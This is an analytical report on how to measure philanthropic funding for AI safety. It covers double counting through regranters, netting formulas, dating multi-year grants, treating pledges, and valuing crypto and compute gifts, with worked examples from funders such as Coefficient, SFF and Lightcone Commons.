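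Charities are smaller and easier to check, but counts of their staff contain errors too. The 2025 count includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. It lists 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, while someone who works there estimated 18. It lists 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, although a member of staff said only about a quarter of its work concerns advanced AI. Counting only that share would reduce the 25 to about six.

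### The 2026 mapping project

In the spring of 2026, a contractor for MATS Research spent several weeks trying to find every AI safety organisation and work out its headcount and annual spending. MATS planned to publish the results later in the year. The contractor worked almost entirely from public information, and *AI safety ecosystem research notes* describes some of the difficulties.

One difficulty was counting staff. People who fund safety groups often become their advisers or leaders, and one funder held senior positions at four organisations. Adding up everyone listed on the staff pages would count him four times. Contractors are undercounted because staff pages can omit them, and the person doing the mapping was not on any organisation's page.

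Another problem was deciding which organisations were active. Many had websites with a statement about the importance of AI safety and a contact address, but no sign of later activity. Assuming each had two staff on ordinary salaries would add spending that never happened. But at least one group that looked dormant may have been working quietly.

Prorating was also difficult. Non-Trivial, which runs a research programme for young people, covers biosecurity, climate and global health as well as AI, and estimates of the AI share of its work ranged from 10% to 25%. On a budget of $1m, that is a difference of only $150,000, but at a university institute spending $20m it would be $3m. The contractor expected such cases to become much more common as AI safety becomes a mainstream concern.

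### Who is missing

The most obvious omission is grants to individuals, who publish no budgets and often have no organisation. Manifund's regranters, for example, gave $12,000 to start an exchange on AI governance and $85,000 for a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI. These grants support a lot of people but account for little of the money. Leaving out everything that Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund gave in 2025 would lower the total by less than 2% of what Coefficient gave.

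University groups' budgets are harder to estimate because their spending sits inside the accounts of much larger institutions. The university may also pay the professor while a foundation pays the students. In that case, multiplying the group's headcount by a non-profit's salary would overstate the students' cost and wrongly count the professor's salary as philanthropic funding. Researchers who work on safety but don't call it that are likely to be left out altogether, as they were in 2017.

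New organisations can take time to reach a compiler's list. Catalyze Impact, which helps founders start AI safety groups, had eleven organisations in its London programme in the winter of 2024–25, and several already had some funding. A list carried over from the previous year would miss all of them. The programme also accepted for-profit founders, so a compiler who added the eleven would need to separate donations from investments.

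Leaving organisations out of a total doesn't always leave out much money. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money", partly because Chinese rules make it difficult for philanthropists to fund independent organisations. Omitting the researchers who do this work makes a headcount too low but hardly changes the total for donations. Estimating their funding from American salaries would overstate donations by millions of dollars.

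Compilers can fill some of these gaps from funders' grant lists, as Farquhar did for universities. Adding a grant this way is safe if the recipient appears nowhere else in the total, but riskier if the money passes through another organisation. For example, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative helps Coefficient administer grants and manages research expenses for 26 groups. If a compiler includes both its budget and the groups' budgets, the same spending can appear twice.

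## Money counted twice through regranting

A top-down tally counts money twice whenever one funder on the list gives to another and the compiler adds up both funders' grants. To correct this, the compiler subtracts the gift, which requires knowing that it took place, that both funders are in the tally, and that the donor's figure includes it.

### The netting formula

For any group of funders over a given period:

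**net total = sum of all funders' grants − transfers between funders in the tally**

Suppose funder A gives away $100m in a year, including $10m to funder B, a regranter. B also raises $8m from small donors, makes $14m in grants, and has $4m left in December. There are three ways to total this.

| Method | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sum of the two grant lists | 100 + 14 | $114m |
| Net outflow to final recipients | 114 − 10 | $104m |
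| Giving by primary donors | 100 + 8 | $108m |

The net outflow is the $90m that A gave directly to final recipients plus the $14m that B granted. The raw sum is $10m higher because it also includes A's gift to B. The primary donors' total is $4m higher than the net outflow because B hasn't granted that money yet. If B had spent $1m on its own staff and kept $3m, the gap would still be $4m.

The raw sum is only $6m above the primary donors' total because B left $4m of the $10m transfer unspent, so comparing the two figures understates the overlap. In a year when B draws on its savings, the net outflow can exceed what donors gave.

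Subtracting the whole $10m that A gave B gives the right outflow, without the need to work out whose dollars B spent. Subtracting only the part of A's money that B passed on leaves the total too high. A supplied 10/18 of B's income, so its share of B's grants would be about $7.8m. Subtracting that from the raw sum leaves $106.2m, which still includes A's $2.2m share of the money in B's account.

A compiler can subtract the regranted $10m from either funder's line. Subtracting it from A's leaves A with $90m and B with $14m, while subtracting it from B's leaves A with $100m and B with $4m. The total is the same, but B looks more than three times as large in the first version. Anyone who uses such a table to rank funders needs to know which line the compiler reduced.

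### Open Philanthropy's gifts to other funders

McAleese uses netting when he subtracts Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) to avoid counting them twice. In 2022, about 40% of the LTFF's funding came from Open Philanthropy, about 50% from direct donations and the rest from other institutions. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF $3.1m, nearly half of what the fund granted that year. McAleese estimates that Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the LTFF together gave about $80m to AI safety in 2023, so counting the $3.1m twice would have raised their combined total by about 4%.

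The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another funder on the list, also gave to the LTFF. In its announcement for the second half of 2023, it recommended $564,000 for the LTFF and listed another $197,659 from Lightspeed Grants. McAleese mentions removing only Open Philanthropy's gifts. If the SFF line includes these two grants, the 2023 total is about $0.76m too high. That is less than 1% of the total, but a quarter of the correction McAleese made.

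The National Science Foundation (NSF) programme, to which Open Philanthropy contributed $5m, could have left a larger overlap, because McAleese's 2024 table has a line for each of them. The effect depends on when the $5m appears in Open Philanthropy's figures:

- If it appears in 2024, that year's total is $5m too high and should be $106.2m.
- If it appears in 2023, the 2023 total is $5m too high. The 2024 total is correct as a measure of outflow, although some of the money left Open Philanthropy a year earlier.
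- If it isn't in Open Philanthropy's AI figures at all, neither total needs correcting.

The largest possible error in the 2024 total is therefore 4.5%.

### One grant in two lists

The same grant can also appear in two lists without any money moving between funders. The formula doesn't help here because there is no transfer to subtract, so the compiler has to find the duplicate and delete it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) total of $21.29m for late 2023 includes Lightspeed's grants, so anyone listing Lightspeed separately has to subtract them from SFF's total. SFF's announcement lists $9.16m for its own process and $9.62m for Lightspeed. Another $2.51m had already gone out in faster grants and in a gift from Tallinn to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, beyond what SFF's process recommended. The separate lines should therefore be $9.62m for Lightspeed and $11.67m for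 SFF.

The same announcement can list three amounts for one grant. For the training programme that became MATS Research, the table shows $48,000 recommended by SFF, $297,818 recommended by Lightspeed and an $885,000 speculation grant, SFF's name for a fast grant made before a round ends. These add up to $1.23m, but the programme was due to receive only $885,000, because under SFF's rules a speculation grant larger than the later recommendation replaces it. A smaller one counts towards the recommendation, so Lightcone Infrastructure's $410,000 included $250,000 that SFF had already awarded.

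An adviser and its client can also both report the same grant. If a compiler listed Good Ventures' AI grants on one line and Coefficient's on another, most of Coefficient's $409m for 2025 could appear twice. That is the largest possible double count in the field. The same problem arises when a compiler lists Longview Philanthropy and one of its clients separately.

Double counting is harder to trace in pooled funds because several backers may each include their contribution in their own totals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as supporters of the AI Safety Fund, along with Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. Some of the $3m that McAleese entered for this fund in 2024 may therefore be philanthropic money, and may also be in Tallinn's or Schmidt's totals. The same double counting could occur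 on a larger scale with the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which pools more than £27m from governments, companies and philanthropic funders. Manifund reports that the individual contributions aren't public.

Recipients' fundraising announcements can cause the same error. BlueDot Impact's chief executive said in September 2026 that it had raised $71m in total. This presumably includes the $25.6m that Coefficient granted it in 2025, so adding the announced total to Coefficient's list would count that grant twice. In a smaller example, Manifund's *Where regrantors give* reports that Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs websites and a conference venue, raised $238,000 on the platform, including $135,000 from Manifund's regranters. Adding the two figures would count the $135,000 twice and give $373,000.

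Halcyon Futures reports that the organisations it has helped start have raised $500m in follow-on funding. Other people gave or invested that money. Treating it as Halcyon's own grantmaking would count the donations twice, because they are already in the donors' records, and would probably add some venture capital to the total.

### How money moved in 2026

Regranting became more complicated in 2026, when new donors joined existing funds and two new regranters began giving on a large scale.

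| Source | Route | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | SFF's main round | $34.10m |
| Moskovitz | SFF's main round | $29.03m |
| Tallinn, Moskovitz, the LTFF and others | Lightcone Commons' first round | About $45m expected |
| Coefficient and others | BlueDot's grants | About $11m expected in 2026 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Manifund | $2.77m by 1 November |
| LTFF | Transformative AI Fund | About $0.9m |

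The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) named Tallinn as the only funder when it opened its 2026 rounds, and expected to distribute $20m to $40m across all of them. Moskovitz then joined and supplied 46% of the money recommended in the main round. SFF's announcement for late 2023 also names a second funder, the Future of Life Institute, and lists at least $1.55m of its grants, although Manifund describes the 2026 round as the first with more than one funder. A compiler who also used the institute's own grant list would have to check it for those grants to avoid counting them twice.

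It isn't clear whether Coefficient's figures also include Moskovitz's $29.03m. Manifund gives SFF and Coefficient separate rows and doesn't address the question. The evidence suggests the money isn't in Coefficient's public lists. SFF published its recommendations, for more than 100 grants, on 30 September. By Manifund's count, over the next two weeks Coefficient's list of 2026 grants from its main AI fund stayed at 75, and its list for global catastrophic risks grew by one grant, worth about $1.2m. If Coefficient had been entering Moskovitz's SFF grants individually, the number of grants and their total value should have risen much more.

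Habryka (2026) also treats Moskovitz and Coefficient separately in *Lightcone Commons*, the launch post for a new platform of that name on which funders choose grants together. The post lists Moskovitz himself as a funder and describes Coefficient as having arranged more than $1bn of his other grants.

Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. Coefficient often adds grants to its database late, and the database still lacked the $160m grant to the research group Resolution that Coefficient had announced in July. Manifund's figure for Coefficient's 2026 giving is also a planned $1bn for catastrophic risks, which could include everything Moskovitz gives to the cause, by any route. Coefficient and SFF's main round would total $1.063bn if the plan excludes his SFF money and $1.034bn if it includes it.

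The uncertainty matters much more for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Its main round grew 84%, from $34.33m in 2025 to $63.13m in 2026. Tallinn was the only funder in 2025, and he contributed almost the same amount in 2026. If Moskovitz's money was already in Coefficient's total, the growth of the SFF round brought almost no extra money into the field.

The sources of the Lightcone Commons round are only partly public. Habryka's tentative list included $10m from Tallinn, about $5m from Moskovitz, about $2m each from the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (a spin-off from the LTFF), and at least $5m from two anonymous donors. Two smaller contributions brought the total to about $24m. By 1 November the platform expected the round to distribute about $45m. The platform still named Tallinn, Moskovitz and the two funds among its backers, but according to Manifund it gave amounts only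 for the two funds. More than $20m of the expected total therefore has no published source.

The same grant can appear in several lists because funders on the platform share costs. Funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder has a budget of $2m and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $4m and would give up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 one to two, and the larger funder pays the remaining $50,000. The smaller funder would list a grant of about $33,000, the larger one would list about $117,000, and the platform could list the full $150,000. Adding all three lists would give $300,000, twice what the project received.

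Lightcone Commons also lets funders give chosen people a budget for immediate grants. If one of these people gives a project $10,000 and the next round allocates $50,000 to it, the first $10,000 of the allocation goes back into that person's budget. The project gets $50,000 in all, but adding the immediate grant to the round's allocation gives $60,000.

The LTFF's closure connects several of these funders. *Closing the LTFF* (2026) reports that, where they had permission, the fund's managers moved almost all its applications to Lightcone Commons. Manifund puts the fund's remaining money at about $3.7m, of which $2.8m was for existing applicants, mostly through the first Lightcone round, and about $0.9m was for starting the Transformative AI Fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) describes this starting money as a seed grant of about $1m. If the LTFF records the seed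 money as a grant and the new fund later grants it to researchers, a total that adds both funds' grants will count it twice.

Manifund's table puts the two funds in one row, with a projected total of $4m for 2026 that seems to be based on the $3.7m left in the LTFF. About $2m of that total is also in Lightcone's row, so the overlap is around half of the two funds' row but less than 5% of Lightcone's.

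BlueDot became a regranter as well as a final recipient in 2026, when it began making many small grants to people and projects alongside its training courses. By 1 November it had awarded $9.15m in 1,276 grants, almost all of them that year. In September it took over Coefficient's programme for people changing careers to work on AI safety and similar risks, with a grant from Coefficient to support it. Awards that Coefficient used to make directly may now appear twice, in its grant to BlueDot and in BlueDot's own grants.

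AISTOF, a fund with several donors, makes some of its grants through Manifund. It gave $1.75m this way in 2025, about 30% of the money donated on the platform that year. In the first ten months of 2026 the share was 39%. Manifund estimates AISTOF's total giving separately, so the same grants probably appear twice in its table, once under AISTOF and once under Manifund.

### How much the overlap matters

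Manifund warns that its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* may count some money in more than one row, such as Coefficient's funding of BlueDot and AISTOF's grants through Manifund. It adds that this "shouldn't substantially change the big-picture numbers". The claim can be tested even where the size of a transfer is unknown, because the overlap through a regranter can't exceed the regranter's total grants. Even if every dollar Manifund gave in 2025 came from other funders in the table, the overlap through Manifund would be only $5.9m.

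The rows for 2025 add up to about $566m. The following table starts with the overlap Manifund has documented, then adds scenarios in which increasing shares of the other funders' money came from other 2025 rows.

| Assumption for 2025 | Possible overlap | Share of the $566m |
|---|---|---|
| Only AISTOF's grants through Manifund | $1.75m | 0.3% |
| Everything Manifund and the LTFF gave | $7.1m | 1.3% |
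| The same, plus everything AISTOF gave | $22.1m | 3.9% |
| The same, plus everything Longview directed | $82.1m | 14.5% |

BlueDot adds almost nothing in 2025, because it gave away less than $10,000 that year. Moskovitz wasn't yet funding SFF, so his money doesn't make SFF's row overlap with Coefficient's. The highest figure is very unlikely, because it would be right only if every Longview client had its own row in the table. But Longview is the only intermediary in the 2025 table large enough to make Manifund's claim wrong, so a better estimate would have to start with Longview's clients.

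The rows for 2026 add up to about $1.85bn in expected giving. The identified overlaps could be as much as $29m of Moskovitz's money in SFF, his $5m in Lightcone Commons, the LTFF's $2m there, BlueDot's $11m and nearly $3m from AISTOF through Manifund. Together these come to about $50m, or 2.7% of the total. If the $20m of Lightcone money with no published source also came from funders already in the table, the share would be just under 4%. Manifund's claim therefore holds for the total, unless much of the money that Longview and other multi-donor funds expect to move comes from funders listed elsewhere in the table.

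The claim is less reliable for individual funders. 46% of SFF's main round and everything BlueDot grants could be money counted twice. This has little effect on the total because Coefficient alone accounts for 72% of the 2025 table and over half of the 2026 table. The overlaps would matter much more in an estimate of how much money came from outside Coefficient.

Small regranters matter even less in cumulative totals. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* puts the LTFF's grants since 2017 at just under $35m, or 1% of the $3.5bn in Manifund's Trace database. Counting the fund's grants twice could not add more than that, even if Open Philanthropy had supplied every dollar.

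### Subtracting too much

A compiler can also make the total too low by subtracting a transfer that was never in it. Suppose funder A, from the earlier example, files its $10m gift to B under "movement building", and the compiler counts only A's AI grants. A's line is then $90m, and adding B's $14m gives the correct outflow of $104m. Subtracting the transfer would give $94m. The total is also $10m too low if one person removes the gift from A's line and another later removes it from B's.

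Correcting for regranting risks subtracting gifts to the LTFF that were never counted, because the fund supported several causes and a donor might not have filed a gift to it under AI. McAleese excluded the gifts from Open Philanthropy's own data, which is safer because the total stays the same if a gift wasn't among the grants selected from that data. Subtracting 40% of the LTFF's income would lower the total whether or not Open Philanthropy's figure included the gifts.

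The correction also depends on which funders are counted. If a compiler leaves out the LTFF, Open Philanthropy's gift to it should stay in, because that money appears nowhere else in the total. Likewise, if the compiler leaves out the NSF to count only philanthropic money, Open Philanthropy's $5m for the NSF programme should stay in.

Leaving out a whole funder because some of its money comes from another one also excludes money that wasn't counted twice. McAleese left Longview out of the 2024 table, which avoided some double counting but also omitted whatever Longview's other clients gave.

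Compilers should subtract only part of a gift to an organisation like BlueDot. They can subtract a gift to a pure regranter in full, because it will eventually grant almost everything it receives. BlueDot also spends donations on its own staff and courses, and is the final recipient of that money. Subtracting the whole $25.6m in 2025 because BlueDot is listed as a funder would have reduced Coefficient's figure by 6% to correct for grants of less than $10,000.

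The amount to subtract from BlueDot's funding also depends on the period the total covers. A 2025 total can include Coefficient's $25.6m grant, and a 2026 total can include BlueDot's $11m of grants, without either total counting any money twice. But when the compiler adds the two years together, any part of the $11m that came from the 2025 grant is counted twice and has to be subtracted.

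## Pledges, multi-year grants and money actually paid

Many of the field's largest grants run for two to five years, so anyone adding up annual funding has to decide how much of each grant to count in each year. They can count the full amount in the year of the award, spread it evenly over the term, or count the money when the donor pays it or when the recipient spends it. This choice can change a single organisation's funding for a given year by a factor of ten or more.

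### One grant dated three ways

In September 2025, Coefficient Giving recommended a three-year grant of $28,675,000 to FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical safety research and runs events for the field. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces Coefficient's entry for the grant. The money was for a larger technical team, an internship and fellowship programme, and a new governance team.

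A compiler needs only the amount and the date to enter the grant in its award year, but annualising it also requires the term. Tracking the actual payments and spending requires a payment schedule or the recipient's accounts. Without either, the last two rows below rest on assumptions. In one, Coefficient pays three equal instalments, one each September. In the other, the grant pays for new staff, who arrive at a steady rate over the first twelve months and then stay. This hiring assumption roughly fits FAR.AI's plans. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes growth from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the next year.

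| Method | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full in the award year | $28.68m | – | – | – |
| Spread evenly over 36 months from September 2025 | $3.19m | $9.56m | $9.56m | $6.37m |
| As paid (assumed instalments) | $9.56m | $9.56m | $9.56m | – |
| As spent (assumed hiring) | $0.64m | $8.92m | $11.47m | $7.65m |

Every row totals $28.68m, but the 2025 figure ranges from $0.64m to the whole grant. Coefficient, the largest funder, lists $324.3m for its main AI fund in 2025, and annualising this one grant would reduce that by $25.5m, or about 8%.

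A compiler who annualises also has to add the parts of earlier grants that fall in the year. FAR.AI had two other multi-year grants from Coefficient. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* lists $2.16m over three years from April 2024, and its *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* lists $6.65m over two years for events and outreach. If the field-building grant began in April 2025, the three grants together contribute $6.4m to an annualised total for 2025. Coefficient's support for FAR.AI in 2025 was $35.3m when counted by award year.

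Even the award-year figure can change later. Coefficient updated the amount of the 2024 grant in July 2025, so anyone who downloaded the entry earlier would have a different number for 2024.

When funding grows steadily, annualising lowers the total by a predictable amount. Suppose that every grant covers its award year and the two years after it, and that awards grow at a rate *g* each year. Then:

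**annualised total = awards this year × [1 + 1/(1+g) + 1/(1+g)²] ÷ 3**

If awards don't grow from year to year, the annualised total equals the year's awards. If they grow by 38% a year, the rate at which Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants grew from 2023 to 2024, the annualised total is 75% of the year's awards. If they double every year, it is 58%. In each case, the choice of method changes the level of the total but not its growth rate.

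That stops being true when growth changes suddenly. If a funder awards $90m in each of two years and $180m in the third, its awards have doubled, but its annualised total rises by only a third, from $90m to $120m. Awards are the better measure of what funders are deciding now, while the annualised figure is a better guide to how much work the field can currently pay for.

A grant's length can also explain an odd figure. Stan described a $36m grant to Redwood Research, which looked too large for one year. Manifund reports that Coefficient has granted Redwood more than $70m over two years, or about $35m a year, so the $36m may be one year's share of that grant. If so, Redwood intends to grow several times over.

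### The 2021 peak

Entering the full value of a multi-year grant in the year it was awarded can create a rise and a fall in funding that the recipient never experienced. The tally behind the $111.2m total for 2024 enters all of Open Philanthropy's five-year, $11m grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in 2021. Spread evenly, the grant comes to $2.2m a year, so the tally's figure for 2021 is $8.8m higher than an annualised one, and its figures for the next four years are each $2.2m lower.

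Total funding in that tally rose by an average of about $13m a year, so the excess in 2021 is about two thirds of a typical year's growth. The effect on the change from 2021 to 2022 is larger, at $11m, because the 2022 total omits the grant entirely.

Suppose Open Philanthropy's other AI grants had totalled $30m in each year from 2020 to 2022. If the five-year, $11m grant to CHAI is counted entirely in 2021, when it was awarded, Open Philanthropy's total rises 37% to $41m that year, then falls 27% to $30m in 2022. If the grant is spread evenly over its five years, the total rises to $32.2m in 2021 and stays there in 2022. A reader of the first series might conclude that Open Philanthropy lost interest in AI safety in 2022, even though CHAI had as much to spend that year as in 2021.

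The moving average that accompanies the tally removes some of this distortion, but it isn't the same as annualising. By the end of the CHAI grant's five-year term, about $0.86m of it has still not appeared in the average. The moving average also spreads every grant over time in the same way, so an $11m grant for one year's work would add $2.64m to the year after the work finished. It is useful when the grants' terms are unknown, but annualising is better when they are known.

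### A spending schedule from 2017

In the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2017 estimate, Farquhar applied one spending schedule to all the grants that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) awarded in 2015: nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later.

Farquhar assumed a delay in spending because money usually takes several months to get through a university's bureaucracy. A professor who wins a grant in the summer may have to wait for the university to set up an account and then for a student to start. Farquhar based the percentages on aggregate data and warned that they would be wrong for individual grants. The split between fields in any one year could also be slightly wrong, because some kinds of research use up their funding faster than others.

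If the schedule applied to all $6.5m of FLI's first round, the spending was about $2.4m in 2016, $2.0m in 2017 and $2.1m later. Entering the round in its award year would change the estimate completely:

| Treatment of FLI's $6.5m | Total for 2015 | Total for 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar's schedule | $3.28m | $6.56m | Doubles |
| In full in 2015 | $9.78m | $4.16m | Falls by more than half |

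The arithmetic in both rows is correct. Donors committed far more in 2015 than the field could spend, and most of the work came later. But the second row would be misleading, because the field's organisations were hiring throughout.

A spending schedule also shows when money will run out. Farquhar noticed that the grants supporting FLI's researchers and the Future of Humanity Institute would end in 2018, potentially creating a "funding cliff". A list of awards shows those grants only in the year they began.

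The same estimate mentions a $27m centre that the MIT Media Lab had just announced, with plans still unspecified. Counting the announcement as 2017 funding for AI safety would have more than tripled Farquhar's forecast for the year, even though a university takes years to hire the people who will spend a new centre's budget.

### How recipients record a promise

A recipient's accounts may not show when the money arrived, because a non-profit can record income when the funder awards the grant, even if the cash comes in over several years.

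Under the Financial Accounting Standards Board's rules for US non-profits, a recipient records an unconditional promise as income in the year the donor makes it, including payments due in later years. It discounts those later payments slightly, because money due later is worth less than money in hand. If the promise is conditional, the recipient records income only as it meets the conditions.

The board clarified in 2018 what makes a promise conditional. The agreement must set a barrier the recipient has to overcome, such as a measurable target, and must release the donor from paying, or let the donor take the money back, if the recipient fails. Neither the passing of time nor a routine annual report counts as a barrier. A three-year grant payable every September, with no other requirements, is therefore unconditional.

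If FAR.AI's grant has three equal instalments and no conditions, and FAR.AI discounts the later ones at 4% a year, it records $27.6m of the grant as income in 2025 and the remaining $1.1m in later years, as the payments come closer. With the spending assumed in the first table, FAR.AI then shows a surplus of about $27m in 2025, followed by apparent losses of roughly $8m, $11m and $8m. These losses appear only because FAR.AI is spending money that it recorded as income in 2025.

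If the second and third instalments depended on hiring targets and FAR.AI met them, it would instead record about $9.6m of income each year. Two organisations with the same cash and staff can therefore report very different incomes because of one clause in their grant agreements. Anyone using income in a bottom-up sum should first check for large promises, or use spending instead.

Some recent gifts to the field have had explicit conditions. Manifund reports that Tallinn's $10m for the first round of Lightcone Commons depended on other funders contributing another $10m. Dustin Moskovitz's contribution was about $5m for that round and $10m over the first year "if it goes well". Whether the round has gone well is a matter of opinion, so a compiler shouldn't count more than the first $5m until Moskovitz gives the rest.

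The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has announced a prize of $5m to $20m for starting a system of inspections between AI companies. Tallinn will contribute at least $5m, plus up to $5m more at a matching rate of 1:2 with other funders. If that means $1 from Tallinn for every $2 from other funders, the maximum is $5m + $5m + $10m, or the advertised $20m. Half of that maximum would come from donors who may not have been found yet, and no money will be paid out unless somebody wins the prize.

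Recipients' announcements tend to use looser language than their accounts. FAR.AI announced that it had "secured over $30 million in funding commitments" during 2025. That figure is neither its income nor its spending for the year. Coefficient's two grants alone total more than $35 million. On the donor side, US private foundations' tax returns list grants paid separately from grants approved for future payment.

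### Promises that changed or failed

All three dating methods assume that the donor eventually pays. The biggest exception so far is the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker set up in February 2022 with money from people who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its grants to AI safety reached about $20m by June and about $32m by the start of August. They included $5m to Ought for its research assistant, Elicit, and $1.5m for alignment theory at Cornell University. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund closed.

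Many recipients had to return money they received from the FTX fund after 11 August. The tally behind the 2024 total therefore leaves out everything the fund gave after 1 August. According to the tally, the $32m may still be too high if the fund never paid some of the earlier grants. The $32m is about 70% of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety the following year, so any total for 2022 depends heavily on how FTX grants are counted.

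A returned grant is hard to record correctly because the donor did pay it. If the recipient had already spent the money, it had to repay the grant out of another donation. Suppose a group spent $200,000 from FTX, then used $200,000 from another donor to return it. A list of awards would show $400,000 for work that cost $200,000. The compiler should delete the FTX grant and keep the replacement.

The Navigation Fund promised $20m a year, but Manifund found that the statement had disappeared from the fund's website and leaves the fund out of its main table. Adding the announced $20m would have raised the 2024 total of $111.2m by 18%, and the error would have recurred every year until someone checked.

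The revisions to SFF's 2026 main round were smaller. The amount SFF expected donors to distribute fell by 2.2%, from $65.08m to $63.64m, and SFF warned that some recommendations could still change. The biggest error was in SFF's original estimate of $14m to $28m, which was less than half of either later figure.

One of the revisions left a grant partly paid. On 3 October SFF withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, over public statements he had made. He had already received a speculation grant, but the funders would not pay the rest, and his name is no longer on the list. The correct entry is the speculation grant alone, which a compiler using the current list would miss. A compiler using a saved copy of the original would count money that Wentworth will never get.

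### The OpenAI Foundation's billion

The OpenAI Foundation has published figures for nearly every stage between a pledge and a payment. In October 2025 it committed $25bn to health and AI resilience, but gave no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Its $1bn pledge followed in March 2026. Manifund summarises a report of 29 September by the news site Inside Philanthropy, which shows how much of this had become grants:

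| Stage, all causes | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pledge without a time frame (October 2025) | $25bn |
| Pledge for the next year (March 2026) | At least $1bn |
| Seven announced commitments (September 2026) | $815m |
| Approved grant agreements (September 2026) | Over $750m |
| Money disbursed (September 2026) | Nearly $200m |

By then the foundation had paid out about a quarter of its announced commitments. Many of the grants were only a few months old and could be payable over several years, so this isn't evidence of a broken promise. The foundation also counts approved grant agreements, not cash, towards its $1bn goal. By December it had approved $1bn in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), so it had met the goal by its own measure.

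Very little of this can yet go into a total for AI safety. In June the foundation was working to finalise more than $130m in AI resilience grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. Manifund's estimate of $250m for 2026 is more than the foundation had paid to all causes by late September, so it may be right for commitments but looks too high for money paid within the year.

The foundation's smaller pledges have turned into grants more quickly. It reopened its fund for community organisations in June 2026 with a new $50m commitment, and by 1 October it had chosen 163 recipients for the full amount, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). None of that money is for AI safety, but it suggests that the foundation can distribute money quickly when it has an open application process, which its AI safety programme lacks.

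### Pledges with a vague timetable

The investor Jan Beckers pledged €50m over three to seven years through the GTR AI Safety Fund, which he launched on 14 September 2026. His pledge is more precise than the $25bn one because it names a period. Manifund counts roughly $10m for 2026, an estimate based on the pledge's yearly average.

That is reasonable for a full year, but only three and a half months of 2026 remained when the fund opened. If the money goes out at an even monthly rate, the 2026 share is between €2.1m and €4.9m. It could be lower if the first grants take time to arrange. It could be higher if Beckers's foundation made other grants earlier in the year, since it has supported groups such as Apollo Research since 2023. The difference is too small to affect the field's total, but the same mistake would matter for a larger donor.

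The wider problem is that current-year totals consist mostly of plans. Manifund's table expects about $1.85bn in 2026. Five of its rows rest largely on what the funders say they intend to give or move, or on an estimate made from such statements:

- Coefficient: $1bn
- OpenAI Foundation: $250m
- Longview Philanthropy: $200m
- Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation: $100m
- Astralis, a European fund with more than a dozen donors: $100m

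Together they account for $1.65bn, or 89% of the total. Their wording varies a lot. Macroscopic plans to give "up to $100m" across all its focus areas, which include animal welfare. Longview has taken down the page with its $200m target. Astralis had "mobilized" more than $60m by August, which could mean money raised, money granted or both.

The table's total for 2025, $566m, consists mostly of grants that funders have already made. The 2026 figure is more than three times as large, partly because it includes money that funders only intend to give. A fair comparison would need either the actual total for 2026, once it is known, or the same funders' forecasts of their 2025 giving, made at the same point in that year.

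Company funding can also be counted in the wrong year if it is recorded under the year it was announced. The Frontier Model Forum announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10m, but most of the money went out in 2024 and 2025.

### Gifts that aren't cash

Gifts of shares, cryptocurrency or computing time also have to be given a cash value. In 2021 FLI received cryptocurrency worth $665m, about six times the $111.2m total for 2024. The $665m figure depends on the market price when the gift arrived, but a very large holder can't sell everything at that price because the sales push it down.

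Suppose a charity receives a million tokens when the price is $10. It records a $10m donation but later sells all the tokens at an average price of $6. The charity has $6m to spend, and its accounts show a $4m loss on investments. The identity that links donations to spending still holds if the loss counts as negative other income: 0 − (−$4m) + $6m = $10m. A compiler who leaves out the loss will find $4m missing and may conclude that the donation was smaller than reported.

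A yearly total is usually better if it leaves out a gift like the $665m donated to FLI in 2021 and counts what the institute later grants or spends. FLI's published grants for 2025 come to $7.08m, so counting the whole donation in 2021 would put decades of grantmaking at that rate into one year. The tally behind the 2024 total leaves the $665m out of its chart but includes two smaller cryptocurrency donations, $15m to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and $25m to FLI. The $25m should be left out if the tally also counts the grants FLI made with it.

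Counting shares as funding creates the same problem on a larger scale. The OpenAI Foundation had assets of about $167bn at the end of 2025, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of this was equity in OpenAI or rights to more of it. The foundation had started the year with about $14m on hand and gave away about $41m. Its assets are a good indication of how much it could eventually give, but counting them as funding would make the total rise and fall with OpenAI's valuation.

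Computing time has no single market price. In October 2026 the chip company NVIDIA committed compute "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, an average of $50 million a year. But that value could be based on NVIDIA's list price, what the researchers would have paid another supplier, or NVIDIA's cost of providing the compute, which may be much lower.

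The price of a given amount of computing also tends to fall. If NVIDIA supplies the same amount each year and the price drops by 20% annually, compute worth $50m in the first year is worth $40m in the second and about $20m in the fifth. The five-year total is then $168m, a third less than announced. Because the gift comes from a company, it falls outside a strictly philanthropic total, but a compiler who includes it should list it separately from cash, since a research group can't use it to pay salaries.

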